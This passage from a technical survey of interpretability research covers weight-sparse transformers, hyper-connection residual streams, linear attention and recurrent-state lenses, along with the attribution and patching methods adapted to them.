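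The disadvantage is that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. At a fixed size, sparser models are also less capable. Making models wider improves both capability and readability, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect to train a leading model this way.

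They therefore also tried to explain an existing model by training a sparse one alongside it. Maps called bridges translate between the two models' activations before each attention layer and MLP. Training requires the combined model to work when the computation switches from one model to the other partway through. When the researchers changed the sparse model's quotation-mark channel from double to single and translated the change into the existing model's activations, the existing model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. These results are preliminary, and the sparse model could still reach the same outputs as the existing one by a different computation, as a transcoder can.

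The circuits may also be misleading. A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results but found evidence that the pruned circuits do not match what the models compute. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that fixing everything outside the circuit at its average is an imperfect test, and Bushnaq and colleagues' pronoun example illustrates the problem.

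Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, remove one MLP weight at a time without first choosing a task. A language model writes a short rule for when the removal matters, and they then test the rule on new text. The rules worked reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% in an ordinary version of that second model. Sparsity clearly helps, but most of the nonzero weights still have no such rule, and a rule for when a weight matters does not explain what the weight does.

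### Several residual streams

New architectures can also violate a tool's assumptions. *Ablate and Rescue* (Peng, Rai and colleagues, 2026) points out that most interpretability methods assume a single residual stream. DeepSeek's V4 models have several parallel streams, an arrangement called hyper-connections. DeepSeek constrains the matrix that mixes the streams so that each row and column sums to 1. Mixing can turn values of 1 and 5 in two streams into 2 and 4, for example, but the total stays at 6. Methods that split the stream into a sum should therefore still work if they also track how strongly each layer writes to each stream.

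Some models hardly use the extra streams. In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) studied small models with four streams. After the early layers, the streams barely mixed, and the layers mostly read from and wrote to one of them. A crosscoder trained on all four also placed most of its features in that stream. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) likewise found little mixing in a model with 0.75 billion parameters. In such models, a lens or SAE on the dominant stream might capture most of what it would in a single-stream model.

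That shortcut is risky, though. Peng and colleagues trained a 781-million-parameter model with four streams, deleted two at a time, and then restored one. When they deleted streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 undid 82% of the damage on average, but restoring stream 1 undid only 67%, although the two streams had similar contents. Comparing what streams represent is therefore not enough to tell which ones the model uses. Alimaskina and colleagues found that giving the streams slightly different starting values made the model use them more evenly and improved its predictions, so future models may rely less on one stream.

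### Linear attention

Ordinary attention keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Linear attention compresses them into a memory matrix $S$ of fixed size. In its simplest form,

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^T, \qquad o_t = S_t\, q_t = \sum_{j \le t} (k_j \cdot q_t)\, v_j$$

A linear attention layer still has queries, keys and values, but no softmax, so a high score at one position does not lower the weight on another. However, old entries stay in the memory and interfere with new ones, according to *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026). Newer versions such as Gated DeltaNet therefore erase or correct old entries, so a token's contribution also depends on the tokens after it.

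Attribution methods have to follow these updates. *DeltaTrace* (2026) passes credit back through each update of Gated DeltaNet's memory. *LaTIM* (2025) rewrites Mamba, a related architecture with a recurrent state, as interactions between pairs of tokens, so researchers can apply tools made for attention.

In recurrent models, lenses also need to read the recurrent state. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, fitted Jacobian lenses to both the residual stream and the recurrent state of Mamba models. On Mamba-2, the state lens found unspoken intermediate concepts better than the residual lens on all six sets of prompts. For order of operations in arithmetic, it scored 0.80 out of 1, compared with 0.46 for the residual lens. Combining both readouts beat the residual lens alone on at least five sets in every Mamba model. Edits were less reliable, because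 when Wang and Reid swapped an intermediate concept, the model often output the new concept itself instead of the answer that followed from it.

Activation patching carries over more easily. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) studies Qwen3.5-9B, which has one softmax attention layer after every three linear ones. The model read a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and had to give the value for one of the keys. One softmax layer looked up the answer, and the paper examines what the linear layers just before it contributed.

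Removing the attention part of those three linear layers cut the softmax layer's attention to the right entry from 0.83 to 0.06. Accuracy stayed at 100% because later softmax layers recovered the answer, so accuracy alone would wrongly suggest that the linear layers do not matter. Patching showed their effect more clearly. When Zeng and colleagues copied the same layers' output at the last position from a prompt about a different key, the model answered with that key's value 99% of the time. The linear layers therefore determine which entry the softmax layer attends to. QK attribution on the softmax layer could trace its query back to the linear layers' output, but explaining how they formed that output would require a tool that can read their memory.
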